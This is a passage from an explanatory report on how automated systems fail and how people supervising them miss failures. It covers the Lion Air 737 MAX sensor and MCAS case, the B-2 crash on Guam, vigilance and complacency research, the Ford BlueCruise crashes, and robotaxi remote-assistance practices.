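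The next chance to catch it came on 28 October 2018 in Denpasar, Bali, when a technician installed the sensor. He lacked the recommended test fixture, so he used the permitted alternative of holding the vane at its centre and end positions and reading the angles on the stall-warning computer. He said the result was satisfactory. His employer's procedures required him to record the angles, but he did not, and the photographs he gave investigators as evidence of the test showed a different aircraft.

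Boeing and US investigators then tried the same test on a sensor with a deliberate error of about 33 degrees. At the centre position the computer showed −31.9 degrees, against a limit of 5 degrees either side of zero, and at one end stop it declared the sensor invalid. An error of 21 degrees would also have been far outside the limit. KNKT could not establish whether the Denpasar test had succeeded, but a properly performed test should have kept the sensor off the aircraft. The technician also checked the sensor's heater and the computer's fault list, but found no fault because neither check measured the angle.

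The safety of the Boeing 737 MAX depended on its software. Boeing had added a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), partly to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s. When a pilot was flying manually with the flaps up and a sensor measured too high an angle of attack, MCAS tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. During development, Boeing raised the maximum tail movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, so two uncorrected activations could move the tail to its nose-down limit.

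Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS as a "major" hazard, on the assumption that pilots would respond quickly and correctly. That category required neither a detailed failure analysis nor a second sensor. Yet Boeing also proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual, arguing that it worked in the background and that existing procedures covered its failure. The FAA agreed, so pilots were expected to correct the failure of a function they had not been told about.

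A cockpit alert could still have revealed the error. Boeing intended every MAX to display "AOA DISAGREE" when the two sensors' readings differed by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds. By mistake, the software displayed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator. About a fifth of airlines had chosen the indicator, but Lion Air was not among them. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided that it didn't affect safety, and scheduled the correction for 2020.

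On the evening of 28 October, the aircraft flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with the new sensor. The stall warning shook the captain's control column, and MCAS pushed the nose down 12 times before the pilots cut the power to the motor that moves the tail, after about 3 minutes 40 seconds. They flew on to Jakarta, trimming the aircraft by hand. In the maintenance log, the captain reported the speed disagreement, the altitude disagreement and a warning light, but left out the stall warning, the nose-down movements and the switches that had stopped them.

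Working from those three symptoms, the Jakarta technician flushed the air-pressure lines and cleaned a connector. His tests passed, and he released the aircraft at 2:30 in the morning. The troubleshooting guides for speed and altitude disagreements didn't include a check of the angle-of-attack values. The guide for the missing alert did, so the alert's absence misled the technician as well as the pilots. From a full log entry, he and the next crew would at least have learned that the aircraft had repeatedly forced its nose down.

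Lion Air 610 took off a few hours later with different pilots. Because it was the first flight of the day, the left flight-control computer was in control, and it used readings from the miscalibrated sensor. MCAS activated repeatedly. The captain held the aircraft level for a time by trimming against it, but he handed control to the first officer without describing the problem, and the first officer did not trim enough. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea about 11 minutes into the flight.

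### The B-2 crash on Guam

A B-2 bomber's software compares the readings of its 24 air-data sensors. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *B-2 Felled By Sensor Problem* reports that on 23 February 2008, before a take-off from Guam, three sensors disagreed with the other 21 and the computers recommended recalibration. The comparison had worked, but the repair that followed made the aircraft unsafe to fly.

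*The Unknown Known* (O'Connor and Lloyd, 2009), a NASA safety briefing based on the Air Force investigation, explains how calibration led to errors in three sensors. The sensors were damp when technicians followed the published procedure and adjusted them to agree with the rest, which cleared the error message. An hour later, the pilots switched on the sensor heaters, as their checklist required. The sensors dried out, and the corrections made while they were damp now made their readings wrong. No new error message appeared because the flight-control system had left its maintenance mode.

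The bomber took off 12 knots slower than its instruments showed. Its computers calculated a negative angle of attack and pitched the nose up to 30 degrees, and it stalled. Both pilots ejected. The Air Force put the loss at $1.4 billion.

Some technicians already knew how to prevent this. In 2006, when moisture in the sensors was a daily nuisance for crews on Guam, the contractor's engineers suggested running the heaters before calibrating. The technique worked, but nobody added it to the procedure or told supervisors about it. AviationPros' *Air Force* (2008) reports that Major General Floyd Carpenter, who led the investigation, said the crash could probably have been avoided if the knowledge had spread through the B-2 programme. It had spread so little that, according to Stars and Stripes, he also said no one had known the sensors to get wet before a flight until the accident.

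O'Connor and Lloyd give several reasons why the technique stayed informal. The error message usually appeared during the rush before take-off, and technicians documented such unscheduled repairs in less detail than planned work. Supervisors concentrated on faults that grounded aircraft, and this one was not known to have grounded any. Most people also thought the job was a harmless adjustment to the altimeter, but the flight controls used the same data.

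The technicians on Guam followed their instructions, so stricter enforcement would not have saved the aircraft. A better procedure would have required them to calibrate the sensors with the heaters on, as they would be in flight. A sign beside the runway giving the airfield's elevation would also have helped, because the pilots could have noticed that the altimeter was 136 feet out as they waited to take off.

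### Robotaxis and driverless trucks

A driverless vehicle combines cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Technicians clean these sensors because dirt hides part of the scene, and calibrate them because a misaligned sensor puts objects in the wrong place. If a knock turns a camera by one degree, an object 100 metres ahead appears about 1.75 metres to the side, roughly half the width of a lane. A stopped car in the vehicle's path could then seem to be in the next lane. A depot technician can find such an error by parking the vehicle in front of targets at measured positions, or by checking whether the camera and the lidar place the same object in the same spot. The order of cleaning and calibration matters, as it does on Guam, because calibrating through a dirty lens may build the effect of the dirt into the correction.

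A software release needs a similar test because a faulty one can affect the whole fleet overnight, while a crooked camera affects only one vehicle. A release can also change how the vehicles use their calibration data, so a sensible process would try the new version on a few vehicles first and keep the old one ready. The company also has to decide in advance which faults keep a vehicle in the depot. A broken cabin light could probably wait, but a mismatch between lidar and camera readings should keep the vehicle there until it is fixed.

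Companies have published little that would let an outsider judge how well they calibrate, test and release their systems. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) is a letter in which Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, answers questions from US Senator Edward Markey about remote assistance. It describes in detail the staff who advise the trucks remotely, including their shift patterns and drug tests. It mentions sensor calibration once, as a skill taught alongside diagnostics and repair in a training programme that Aurora launched with a Dallas garage. It gives no tolerances, inspection intervals or list of faults that ground a truck, but these omissions are not a sign of poor maintenance because the senator had not asked about it.

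In *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed an anonymous contractor who worked at Waymo's parking depots in San Francisco. The contractor, an L1 in what they called a very hierarchical system, spent much of the job managing zones of a parking lot and also cleaned up after passengers. This is one person's account in an outlet openly hostile to Waymo, and it can't establish how well the company maintains its sensors. It does suggest that some of the people who handle the cars most often are junior contractors. They may be the first to notice a cracked sensor cover, so it matters whether they can have a car held back.

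### The handover record

Batam Aero Technic, which maintained Lion Air's aircraft, sensibly required technicians to record the exact figure for any test with a tolerance. A note that the result was "within tolerance" was not normally enough. An exact figure allows someone else to spot a mistake, and a technician cannot easily supply one without doing the test. The table shows what a full record of the Denpasar repair might have contained. The first five entries are based on the company's manual and the case itself, and the last two on the failures in Florida and on Guam.

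| Entry | What it might have said in Denpasar |
|---|---|
| Symptoms, and what the crew did about them | Speed and altitude flags on several flights; automatic throttle disconnected during take-off |
| Parts removed and installed | Sensor 21401 out, sensor 14488 in |
| Procedure used | Alternative installation test, with the manual's revision date |
| Measured values and limits | Centre position 21° out; limit 5°; test failed |
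| Release | Name of the person who signed, and the time |
| Test equipment and settings | Which instrument, and the position of any switch that changes its readings |
| Conditions and departures from the manual | Sensor dry or damp; any step skipped or added |

Records also have to show when a fault keeps recurring. Lion Air counted a fault as repetitive if it recurred twice in 30 days, while Batam Aero Technic's threshold was three times. The log for 26 and 27 October contained two reports of the warning flags, but the flight recorder showed that they had appeared three times. The aircraft's maintenance computer also stored a fault history, but Batam Aero Technic did not use it to monitor recurring problems.

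### Who may refuse release

A technician with release authority can refuse to sign, and in Denpasar one kept the aircraft on the ground for most of a day while he waited for the replacement sensor. The night before, however, a technician in Manado had skipped a wiring check because of rain and the risk of lightning, reset the system until its tests passed, and suggested to the pilots that Denpasar would be a better place to fix the problem. KNKT found that he had released the aircraft knowing that the fault might return.

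The captain can also refuse an aircraft. Airlines have a minimum equipment list of what may be broken when an aircraft departs, and anything essential to safe flight that is not on the list has to work. The MAX's list did not include the airspeed indicator or the altimeter, so both had to work. On the flight from Manado, the captain's readings had probably failed soon after engine start, so under Lion Air's own rules the pilots should have turned back before take-off instead of continuing to Denpasar.

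A driverless truck has no driver who can refuse to take it out, so the company has to give that authority to someone on the ground and protect that person when a refusal delays a delivery. Aurora says that any employee can report a safety concern without retaliation, and that its safety organisation tracks each report until it is resolved. That is valuable, but a truck can still leave before anyone reviews the report. A technician who doubts a calibration needs the authority to keep the truck in the depot until someone has measured the calibration again.

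## Why people miss failures in systems they watch

Once a technician has released a system, its supervisor has to notice any problems that the engineers' thresholds and the technicians' checks missed. People often fail to, and psychologists have found at least two separate causes. Attention to a dull display declines during a watch, even when the watcher has nothing else to do. People also check a machine less once they think they know how it behaves, especially if other work needs their attention. A rest can restore a tired supervisor's attention, but she may still assume afterwards that the machine is fine.

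### The decline of attention

In the 1940s, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why radar operators missed signals during long watches. He built a "Clock Test", in which people watched a pointer move round a dial in single steps and had to report an occasional double step. Accuracy fell by about 10 per cent after the first half-hour, then declined more gradually over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. People who took a half-hour break after their first half-hour recovered fully. Feedback on their performance also helped, and amphetamines helped for a while.

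A loss of about a tenth is smaller than the phrase "zoning out" might suggest. But the double steps in the Clock Test came far more often than failures do in a well-built machine, so the test can't show how well someone watches for an event that happens once a year.

The decline also appears in simulated driving. In one experiment, participants sat in a simulated partially automated car for 40 minutes and watched for hazards that the automation might fail to handle. They detected fewer hazards as time went on. They also did worse when the experimenters made the hazards' locations less predictable or increased the number of events. Participants reported high workload and stress.

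These results bear on a dispute about why people stop noticing failures. A busier scene should help if attention declines because too little happens, but it should make things worse, as it did here, if watching for a rare event is hard work that uses up a limited mental capacity. The NTSB attributes drivers' mind-wandering to a lack of stimulation, and both explanations may be right in different settings. Still, a company that adds displays to keep its supervisors interested could tire them faster.

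### Why people stop checking a steady machine

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simple PC flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored the gauges for malfunctions. For some participants the software caught the same share of malfunctions throughout, and for others the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant software were substantially worse than the others at catching the malfunctions their software missed.

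*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report from the same research group, gives more detail on what appears to be the first of the paper's two experiments. In it, 24 adults each completed twelve ten-minute blocks. In every block, 16 malfunctions pushed a gauge's pointer away from its normal position. When the software detected one, a red light came on and the software corrected the fault in four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

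In the constant condition, the software caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions for half the participants and 9 of the 16 for the other half. In the variable condition, it switched between these two levels from one block to the next. The two groups performed similarly in the first block. After the fourth block, participants with variable software were catching more than 80 per cent of the malfunctions it missed, while the rate stayed low for those with constant software. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters turned the software off, so participants had to catch every malfunction themselves. The constant group improved but never reached the variable group's level, although both had done equally well by hand at the start.

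In the constant condition, the software's level of reliability made no significant difference to how well participants spotted the malfunctions it missed, even though the worse software missed 70 over the ten automated blocks and the better software missed 20. The experimenters had predicted that consistency would matter. Following the psychologist Ellen Langer, they argued that people form a fixed idea of a device if it behaves the same way each time they meet it, and then stop revising that idea.

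The evidence that reliability doesn't matter is weaker. The constant condition had few participants, and even its better software missed one malfunction in eight, which is too many for a car. On real roads, reliability does seem to matter. The NTSB cites research that compared an earlier and a later version of one carmaker's partial automation system. The later version steered for longer without interruption, and drivers using it did considerably more things unrelated to driving.

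The second experiment in the 1993 paper shows that people could catch the failures when watching the gauges was their only task. They did so very efficiently, whether the software's reliability was constant or variable. This doesn't contradict Mackworth, since the sessions lasted only half an hour. In the first experiment, people had been attending to the steering and fuel. The experimenters had told them to focus on those because software would handle the gauges, but had also warned them that it wasn't completely reliable.

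It may therefore be unfair to call the participants complacent. Someone with three tasks and a machine that does one of them should spend less time on that one, though the experiment doesn't establish how much less would have been sensible. Most supervisors also have several tasks. A person who watches a delivery robot while answering customers' messages has to divide her attention as the participants did, and the company that assigns her the messages partly determines how many failures she will miss.

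### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist, set out the best-known account of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate most of a job and leave the operator the parts they could not automate, along with the exhausting task of monitoring the machine. Because the machine now does the routine work, she no longer practises her skills. When it fails, often in an unusual situation, she must take over the hardest part of the job with little recent practice. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated systems need more training than before, although they might seem to need less.

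Later evidence supports her view of monitoring. The 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues also describes an experiment in which software took over one of three flight tasks at a time and occasionally did it slightly wrong. Participants afterwards reported noticing 50 per cent of these deviations in steering, 40 per cent in gauge-watching and only 25 per cent in fuel management. The experimenters had tried not to encourage participants to search actively for deviations, so these figures measure what people notice in passing rather than the best they can do.

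Professional crews miss things too. Barshi gives the example of Korean Air Lines flight 007, which a Soviet fighter shot down in 1983 after it strayed off course. Its pilots probably did not realise that the autopilot had stayed in "heading" mode instead of switching to "navigation" mode. He calls supervising automation the tricky position, because it is easy to control a well-designed machine directly or to ignore one whose behaviour doesn't matter.

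The same 1992 experiment offers less support for Bainbridge's claim about lost skills. Participants did a task by hand for ten minutes, let the software do it for ten, and then did it by hand again. They were not significantly worse the second time. But ten minutes is too short to lose a skill, so this result is weak evidence about a pilot who hasn't flown by hand for months. The experimenters left open whether longer periods of automation would impair manual performance.

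The two fatal Ford crashes described earlier also fit only part of her argument. Avoiding them required the drivers to brake or change lanes, which they did every day. The drivers failed at monitoring, before any lack of practice could matter.

### The San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a man was driving a Ford Mustang Mach-E on an interstate in San Antonio, Texas, with BlueCruise in hands-free mode, following directions to a charging station. A Honda was stopped in his lane ahead. The driver of a Chevrolet in front of him changed lanes just in time to avoid the Honda, but the Ford hit it at 74.7 mph, killing the Honda's driver.

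At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, a woman in another hands-free Mach-E drove into a work zone in Philadelphia at about 72 mph, where the limit was 45. Two cars were stopped in her lane. The driver ahead of her swerved around them, lost control and hit a barrier. Her car then hit the two stopped cars, and both of their drivers died.

Neither Ford driver braked or steered before impact. The cars did not either, because the cruise control was not designed to slow for stationary vehicles at those speeds and the emergency braking did not detect a hazard. The NTSB concluded that both drivers had an adequate opportunity to see the danger and avoid it.

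Ford had built a driver monitoring system to prevent this kind of inattention. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's head and eyes, and software assigns each look to a zone, such as the windscreen, the central screen, a side window or the floor. Only looks at the windscreen count as attentive. If the driver looks anywhere else for five continuous seconds, the system displays a message and sounds a chime. If she is looking at the instrument panel, the chime comes three seconds after the message. If she still doesn't look up, the alerts become more urgent, with a continuous sound and a warning she can feel. As a last resort, the car brakes to about 6 mph if it detects the lane lines and no vehicle ahead, or to a complete stop if it can't detect the lines.

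This sequence would probably wake a sleeping driver or get a driver who had stopped watching the road altogether to look up. But a forward glance of 0.2 seconds is normally enough to reset the five-second timer. A driver who repeatedly looked at a screen for 4.8 seconds and glanced up for 0.2 could spend 96 per cent of an hour looking away from the road without triggering an alert.

The San Antonio driver's last five seconds followed a milder version of this pattern. He looked at the central screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2. In total, he looked at the road for one second while the car travelled about 167 metres. (Elsewhere the NTSB says he looked at the road for at most 0.4 seconds, but the glances it lists add up to one second.) Each look at the screen was shorter than the two-second maximum recommended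 by US guidelines for in-car devices, so each would have seemed acceptable by itself. The software rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

He had also received two alerts for looking away, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. Investigators estimate that he looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. The second alert may have made him look up, but three seconds later he was looking at the screen.

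In Philadelphia, the software recorded the driver as looking towards the windscreen throughout the last five seconds. But a photograph the system took two seconds before impact showed her holding a rectangular object, apparently at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators recreated her posture in a parked Mach-E and asked a volunteer to look directly at a phone held in the same place. Whether he held the phone upright or sideways, the software classed his gaze as "Front Windshield". The camera points at the driver's face from the steering column and can't capture an object between the top of the wheel and the windscreen, so the software couldn't distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held there.

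The volunteer was a man three inches taller than the driver, so the reconstruction was not exact, and the NTSB says only that she was likely using her phone. But the test showed that she could have used a phone this way without triggering an alert.

### Causes and recommendations

According to the NTSB, the San Antonio crash probably happened because the driver relied too much on the automation, became distracted, likely by the navigation system, and failed to respond. It also happened partly because the car could not detect and respond to the Honda, and because the Honda was stopped in the middle of a highway, possibly because its driver was impaired by alcohol.

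In the Philadelphia crash, the Ford driver had been drinking. According to the NTSB, she failed to respond because of alcohol impairment, possibly made worse by cannabis; distraction, likely by her phone; and overreliance on and misuse of the automation. Her speed contributed, as did Ford's failure to integrate its speed-limiting feature properly with BlueCruise. At 45 mph, the car's warning and emergency braking systems would have been more likely to alert her sooner or make the crash less severe.

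Because alcohol was involved, the Philadelphia crash is weak evidence about how automation affects a sober driver's attention. It does show another gap in the monitoring, which Ford designed to detect distraction but not drowsiness or impairment. Ford's separate drowsiness feature relies on changes in how the driver steers, so it works only during manual steering.

Ford's system did not meet the requirements for the top ratings from Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates new cars for safety. Those requirements suggest that carmakers could have done better with similar technology.

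| Driver's behaviour | Ford's system in the 2022 Mach-E | Euro NCAP's requirements |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted together | Detected when they total 10 seconds within 30 |
| Looking back at the road | 0.2 seconds usually resets the timer | 2 seconds needed to reset the count of short looks |
| Holding a phone near the top of the wheel | Not detected | Phone use must be detected |

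The San Antonio driver spent 14 to 20 seconds looking away, which would have exceeded the ten-second limit unless he had looked at the road for two seconds at a stretch in between. It is less clear whether a third alert would have changed his behaviour, because he had already returned to the screen after two.

The NTSB recommended that Ford's new cars warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up, tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone in front of it, and time their alerts to keep drivers from looking away for long. It asked NHTSA to require much the same of all new cars with partial automation. It also repeated its recommendation that new vehicles detect alcohol-impaired drivers and prevent or limit their driving. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new vehicles since July 2026, but the United States has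 no equivalent standard.

### Which remedies have a measured effect

Rest has the clearest measured effect on declining attention, since Mackworth's participants recovered fully after half an hour of rest. A control room could apply this by rotating staff between watching and other duties, but a lone driver would have to stop to take a break. Rotation also doesn't help when supervisors are convinced that the machine works, because a rested replacement who shares that belief will check as little as the person she replaced.

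Practice failures might counter that belief. A company could insert simulated faults into a supervisor's display at irregular intervals and see whether she catches them. Parasuraman and colleagues found a large advantage for variable reliability, which makes this plausible, although they varied how often the software really failed and did not test drills. Their results also suggest that frequency alone is not enough, because participants who faced 70 failures at a constant rate did no better than those who faced 20. Drills might therefore work best if their number changed from day to day. They are feasible in a simulator or a control room, but a carmaker could not safely fake a steering failure on a motorway.

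Designers can also keep the person active. In the 1992 experiment on handing tasks back and forth, people steered and watched the gauges better while software took over another task for ten minutes, though these benefits shrank with practice. The NTSB cites research on cars that let the driver steer along with the automation. These cars hold the centre of the lane less precisely, and drivers stay more engaged because they can feel this. BlueCruise allowed small steering corrections, but neither driver was making any before the crashes. Shared steering also helps only in systems that require hands on the wheel.

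Activity helps only if it involves the thing the person is supposed to watch. The participants who missed failing gauges were busy steering and managing fuel, and the San Antonio driver was busy with navigation. Giving a supervisor extra duties to keep her awake may recreate the conditions in which people missed the most failures.

Gaze monitoring measures a driver's attention more directly than the main alternative, a sensor that detects force on the steering wheel. In an earlier fatal crash in Williston, Florida, a Tesla driver used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip, and the sensor detected his hands for a total of 25 seconds. In a recent study of a hands-on system, drivers received a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, so many evidently treated the warnings as routine. The NTSB considers Ford's use of a camera an improvement but does not say how many crashes such cameras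 prevent.

Even perfect gaze monitoring would not prevent every failure, because drivers sometimes see a hazard in good time and wait for the car to deal with it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, surveyed owners of partially automated cars from three manufacturers. Depending on the manufacturer, 12 to 52 per cent of owners were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, and the more comfortable owners reported doing more things unrelated to driving while at the wheel.

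Outside driving, the person may look straight at an error without recognising it. Gaube and colleagues point out that people who oversee AI systems can fail to detect wrong outputs, and that success depends partly on whether the errors are detectable. A small bleed that software has missed on a brain scan may not be as obvious to someone looking at it as a stopped car is, so tracking the radiologist's eyes would offer little protection.

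Barshi puts more weight on what the machine displays. He wants systems to show their current state, any change they are about to make, and any condition that prevents that change. The green "OK" light in the 1992 experiment is an example of what to avoid, because it stayed on while the software was missing a fault. He also advises supervisors to keep a "proper paranoia", which means expecting that even a very reliable machine may surprise them at any minute. Both suggestions are sensible, but he gives no measurements of how much either helps, and the experiments on steady machines suggest that this paranoia is hard to keep up.

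For drivers, the most useful test is whether partially automated cars crash less. In 2024 the IIHS and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, reported little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. This doesn't rule out a benefit, and the crash-avoidance features sold with it, such as automatic emergency braking, may well have one. But if a machine and an attentive driver are safer together than the driver alone, the finding is hard to explain unless many drivers of these cars are inattentive.

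US crash reports can't settle the question. Carmakers must report certain crashes involving partial automation to NHTSA, but Ford learned of the San Antonio crash only because its staff saw the driver's post on an online forum two weeks later. Tesla filed about 85 per cent of these reports between July 2021 and December 2025, largely because its cars transmit crash data automatically. Insurance claims avoid this problem because owners have a reason to report damage themselves, but a claim doesn't normally show whether the automation was on. The NTSB has asked NHTSA to require cars with partial automation to record when the system was engaged and which alerts the driver received, and to notify the manufacturer after a reportable crash.

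## How a system asks a person for help

Most companies that run driverless vehicles have the vehicle's software send a question to a remote person when it cannot settle something by itself, rather than relying on remote staff to watch for rare failures. They call this remote assistance. The person gives information or advice, while the vehicle still does the driving.

### From doubt to answer

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies to ask how their remote assistance works. Their replies describe much the same sequence.

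Suppose a removal van blocks a driverless taxi's lane. The software first flags the situation as uncertain, perhaps because the only way past breaks one of its ordinary driving rules. The taxi then slows or stops. Motional's robotaxis typically send requests for help while stationary or moving very slowly, and the requests include a proposed plan. Waymo's cars sometimes send a question even when the software could confidently proceed, and the software keeps making driving decisions while it waits for an answer.

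Waymo then passes the request to an available human assistant certified for that type of question, since the work ranges from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The assistant looks at pictures from the vehicle. At Zoox, another robotaxi company, assistants can also hear the surroundings and see what the software intends to do. The assistant then answers the question, approves the plan or suggests a different path.

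The software checks the suggestion against what the sensors currently detect. In an example from Waymo, an assistant suggested a path, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter that path. Once the road was clear, the car reversed to make space, the assistant proposed that it rejoin the road, and it did. If no suggestion works, the vehicle stays where it is, and Motional may send someone to deal with it in person.

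Waymo's remote assistants answer a car's request in "a matter of seconds" on average. A car at 35 mph covers about 16 metres every second, so an answer would usually arrive too late to prevent a collision, and Waymo says it does not use remote assistance to do so. In January 2026, one of its cars braked from 17 mph but still hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the remote assistant called 911 after the collision and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb.

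### Questions the software never sends

*Advice, not control* contrasts Waymo's remote assistants with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight throughout (Waymo, 2026). The assistants do not continuously monitor a vehicle or set of vehicles, and Waymo's reply to Markey adds that the company does not expect them to identify when a car needs intervention. The assistants therefore provide no check when a car confidently misreads a scene, as the delivery robot does when it mistakes wet concrete for firm pavement. A passenger might notice the error, but many driverless cars travel empty between trips.

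The other companies' arrangements are similar, though some describe them less clearly. Zoox writes that its staff monitor the fleet, but also that they are not "in the loop" until the software sends a request. Tesla's assistants watch a queue of requests from cars and passengers, and they cannot connect to a car whenever they like.

An engineer has to set the threshold of doubt at which the system asks a person for help. Waymo says its software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an assistant answers, which suggests a fairly low threshold. That seems sensible, because a needless question takes little more than a few seconds of someone's time. However, lowering the threshold doesn't help with errors that the software makes with high confidence, and those may be the ones that most need a person's review.

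The mix of questions also changes as the software improves. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 per cent. These are shares, so they don't show whether the total fell, but they suggest that assistants now spend most of their time on other kinds of problem. If those problems are harder, Bainbridge's point that automation leaves people the difficult work applies.

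### What the seven companies allow

Six of the seven companies say their assistants cannot drive the vehicle. The exception is Tesla, whose staff can, as a last resort, take direct control of a stationary or nearly stationary car and drive it at up to 10 mph. This is continuous control rather than remote assistance. Tesla says it lets staff move a badly placed car without waiting for emergency services or a company representative.

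A small exception to Waymo's position is that specially trained staff can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, to get it out of a lane on a fast road. In February 2026 Waymo said that nobody had used this tool outside training.

The table combines the companies' letters with follow-up answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The delays are one-way transmission times and exclude the time a person needs to think and reply.

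| Company | What remote staff may do | Reported delay | Working hours | If the connection fails or nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice | Not given | 12-hour shifts | Truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms | 7¾-hour shifts | Not stated in its letter |
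| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest a path | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | Not given | Car stops in a safe position |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms | Not given | Vehicle comes to a safe state |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, drive at up to 10 mph | Not given | About 7½ hours of active work | Not stated in its letter |
| Waymo | Give advice; prompt a 2 mph move in rare cases | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad | Typically 9-hour shifts | Car keeps driving itself and looks for a place to pull over |
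| Zoox | Give guidance or suggest a path | Worst case 333 ms | Not given | Car can pull over by itself |

All seven companies require their assistants to hold a driving licence, although Motional exempts a few who cannot get one because of a physical disability. Only Waymo has assistants overseas. About half of its assistants work in the Philippines and hold Philippine licences, while a team in the United States handles collisions and other complex events.

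The differences in working hours are hard to judge. May Mobility gives its assistants a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, while Aurora mentions lunch and additional breaks during a 12-hour shift but doesn't say how long they are. Mackworth's findings on long radar watches don't transfer directly, because these assistants answer questions rather than watch for rare signals. But each question may come from a vehicle they haven't been following, and they then have a few seconds to make sense of an unfamiliar street.

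Waymo measures its assistants on correctness and handling time, and Motional also tracks how long they take to resolve a request. Speed matters when a car is blocking a lane, but if managers reward speed too heavily, assistants may answer before they have looked properly.

### Delay, licences and the missing numbers

Markey's office treats these replies as evidence of serious risk, though some of its inferences are stronger than others. It argues that milliseconds matter when a vehicle is suddenly in danger, and that the range of reported delays shows each company setting its own safety threshold. But the companies reported measured delays, not the longest delay they would accept. The office also cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote *driving* dangerous, but acknowledges that no study or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance.

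A more useful measure would be how old the picture is when the vehicle acts on the answer. If the picture and the reply each take a quarter of a second to transmit, and the assistant takes four seconds to respond, the picture is 4.5 seconds old by then. Moving the assistant from the Philippines to Arizona would save about 0.2 seconds, on Waymo's figures, leaving about 4.3 seconds in which a pedestrian could step off the kerb. None of the letters gives the worst case for the whole exchange, although Markey had asked for it.

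The companies also say that their vehicles remain safe if nobody answers. Markey's office replies that a vehicle that must pull over until it reconnects depends on the connection. Both claims can be true, because a vehicle may be able to stop safely without help but unable to finish its trip. But the office is right that the companies are assuming the vehicle can find a safe place to stop without advice. A taxi that waits in a traffic lane is in a stable state but may still endanger others.

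The office argues that a foreign driving licence does not show knowledge of American road rules. Waymo says it trains its overseas assistants in local rules and retrains all assistants every six months. Error rates for each location would help settle the matter, but Waymo doesn't give them in its letter.

All seven companies refused to say how often their vehicles receive help. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and said the raw number of requests was not material, because so many resolve without an answer. May Mobility said companies' figures are not comparable and could mislead. Markey's office suspects that the cars still rely heavily on people, but the refusals aren't evidence either way.

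Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any time and provides more than 400,000 paid trips a week, so staff time averages less than two minutes per trip, including time spent waiting for requests. That is too little for a person to guide every trip from start to finish, but it would allow several short questions on each one.

The most important figure is how often remote assistants' answers are wrong, which even an exact count would leave out. Markey asked for details of any crash, near miss or disengagement to which remote assistance had contributed. Motional said it had no such crashes or near misses. In a letter dated 17 February 2026, Waymo withheld its response as confidential business information. Five weeks earlier, one of its assistants in Michigan had given a wrong answer about a school bus in Texas, an error the public learned about from federal investigators.

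### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car approaching from the other direction was the first vehicle to stop, according to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

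Three cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went past. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. The driver behind it followed, and nobody was hurt.

Five human drivers broke the same law at the same stop, so the mistake was not unique to driverless cars. But the Waymo car had correctly stopped, and it moved off after a person gave it false information. If the software had not asked for help, it might have kept the car there until the bus left, or it might have driven on anyway.

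The wording of the question may have made matters worse. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active. An assistant who misread the vehicle and one who missed the lights would both answer "No", and the software could not tell the two mistakes apart. This is a weakness whether or not it caused the error. The NTSB has not said what pictures the assistant saw, how long the answer took or why it was wrong.

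Markey's office asks whether the assistant held a US licence and whether a slow connection delivered outdated information. Neither seems a likely explanation. The assistant worked at one of Waymo's American centres, where the median delay is about 150 milliseconds, and the car had stopped for the bus before it sent the question. A picture a fraction of a second old would probably have shown the same flashing lights. The office's third question, why the car followed unsafe advice, is much harder to answer.

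### The recall a month earlier

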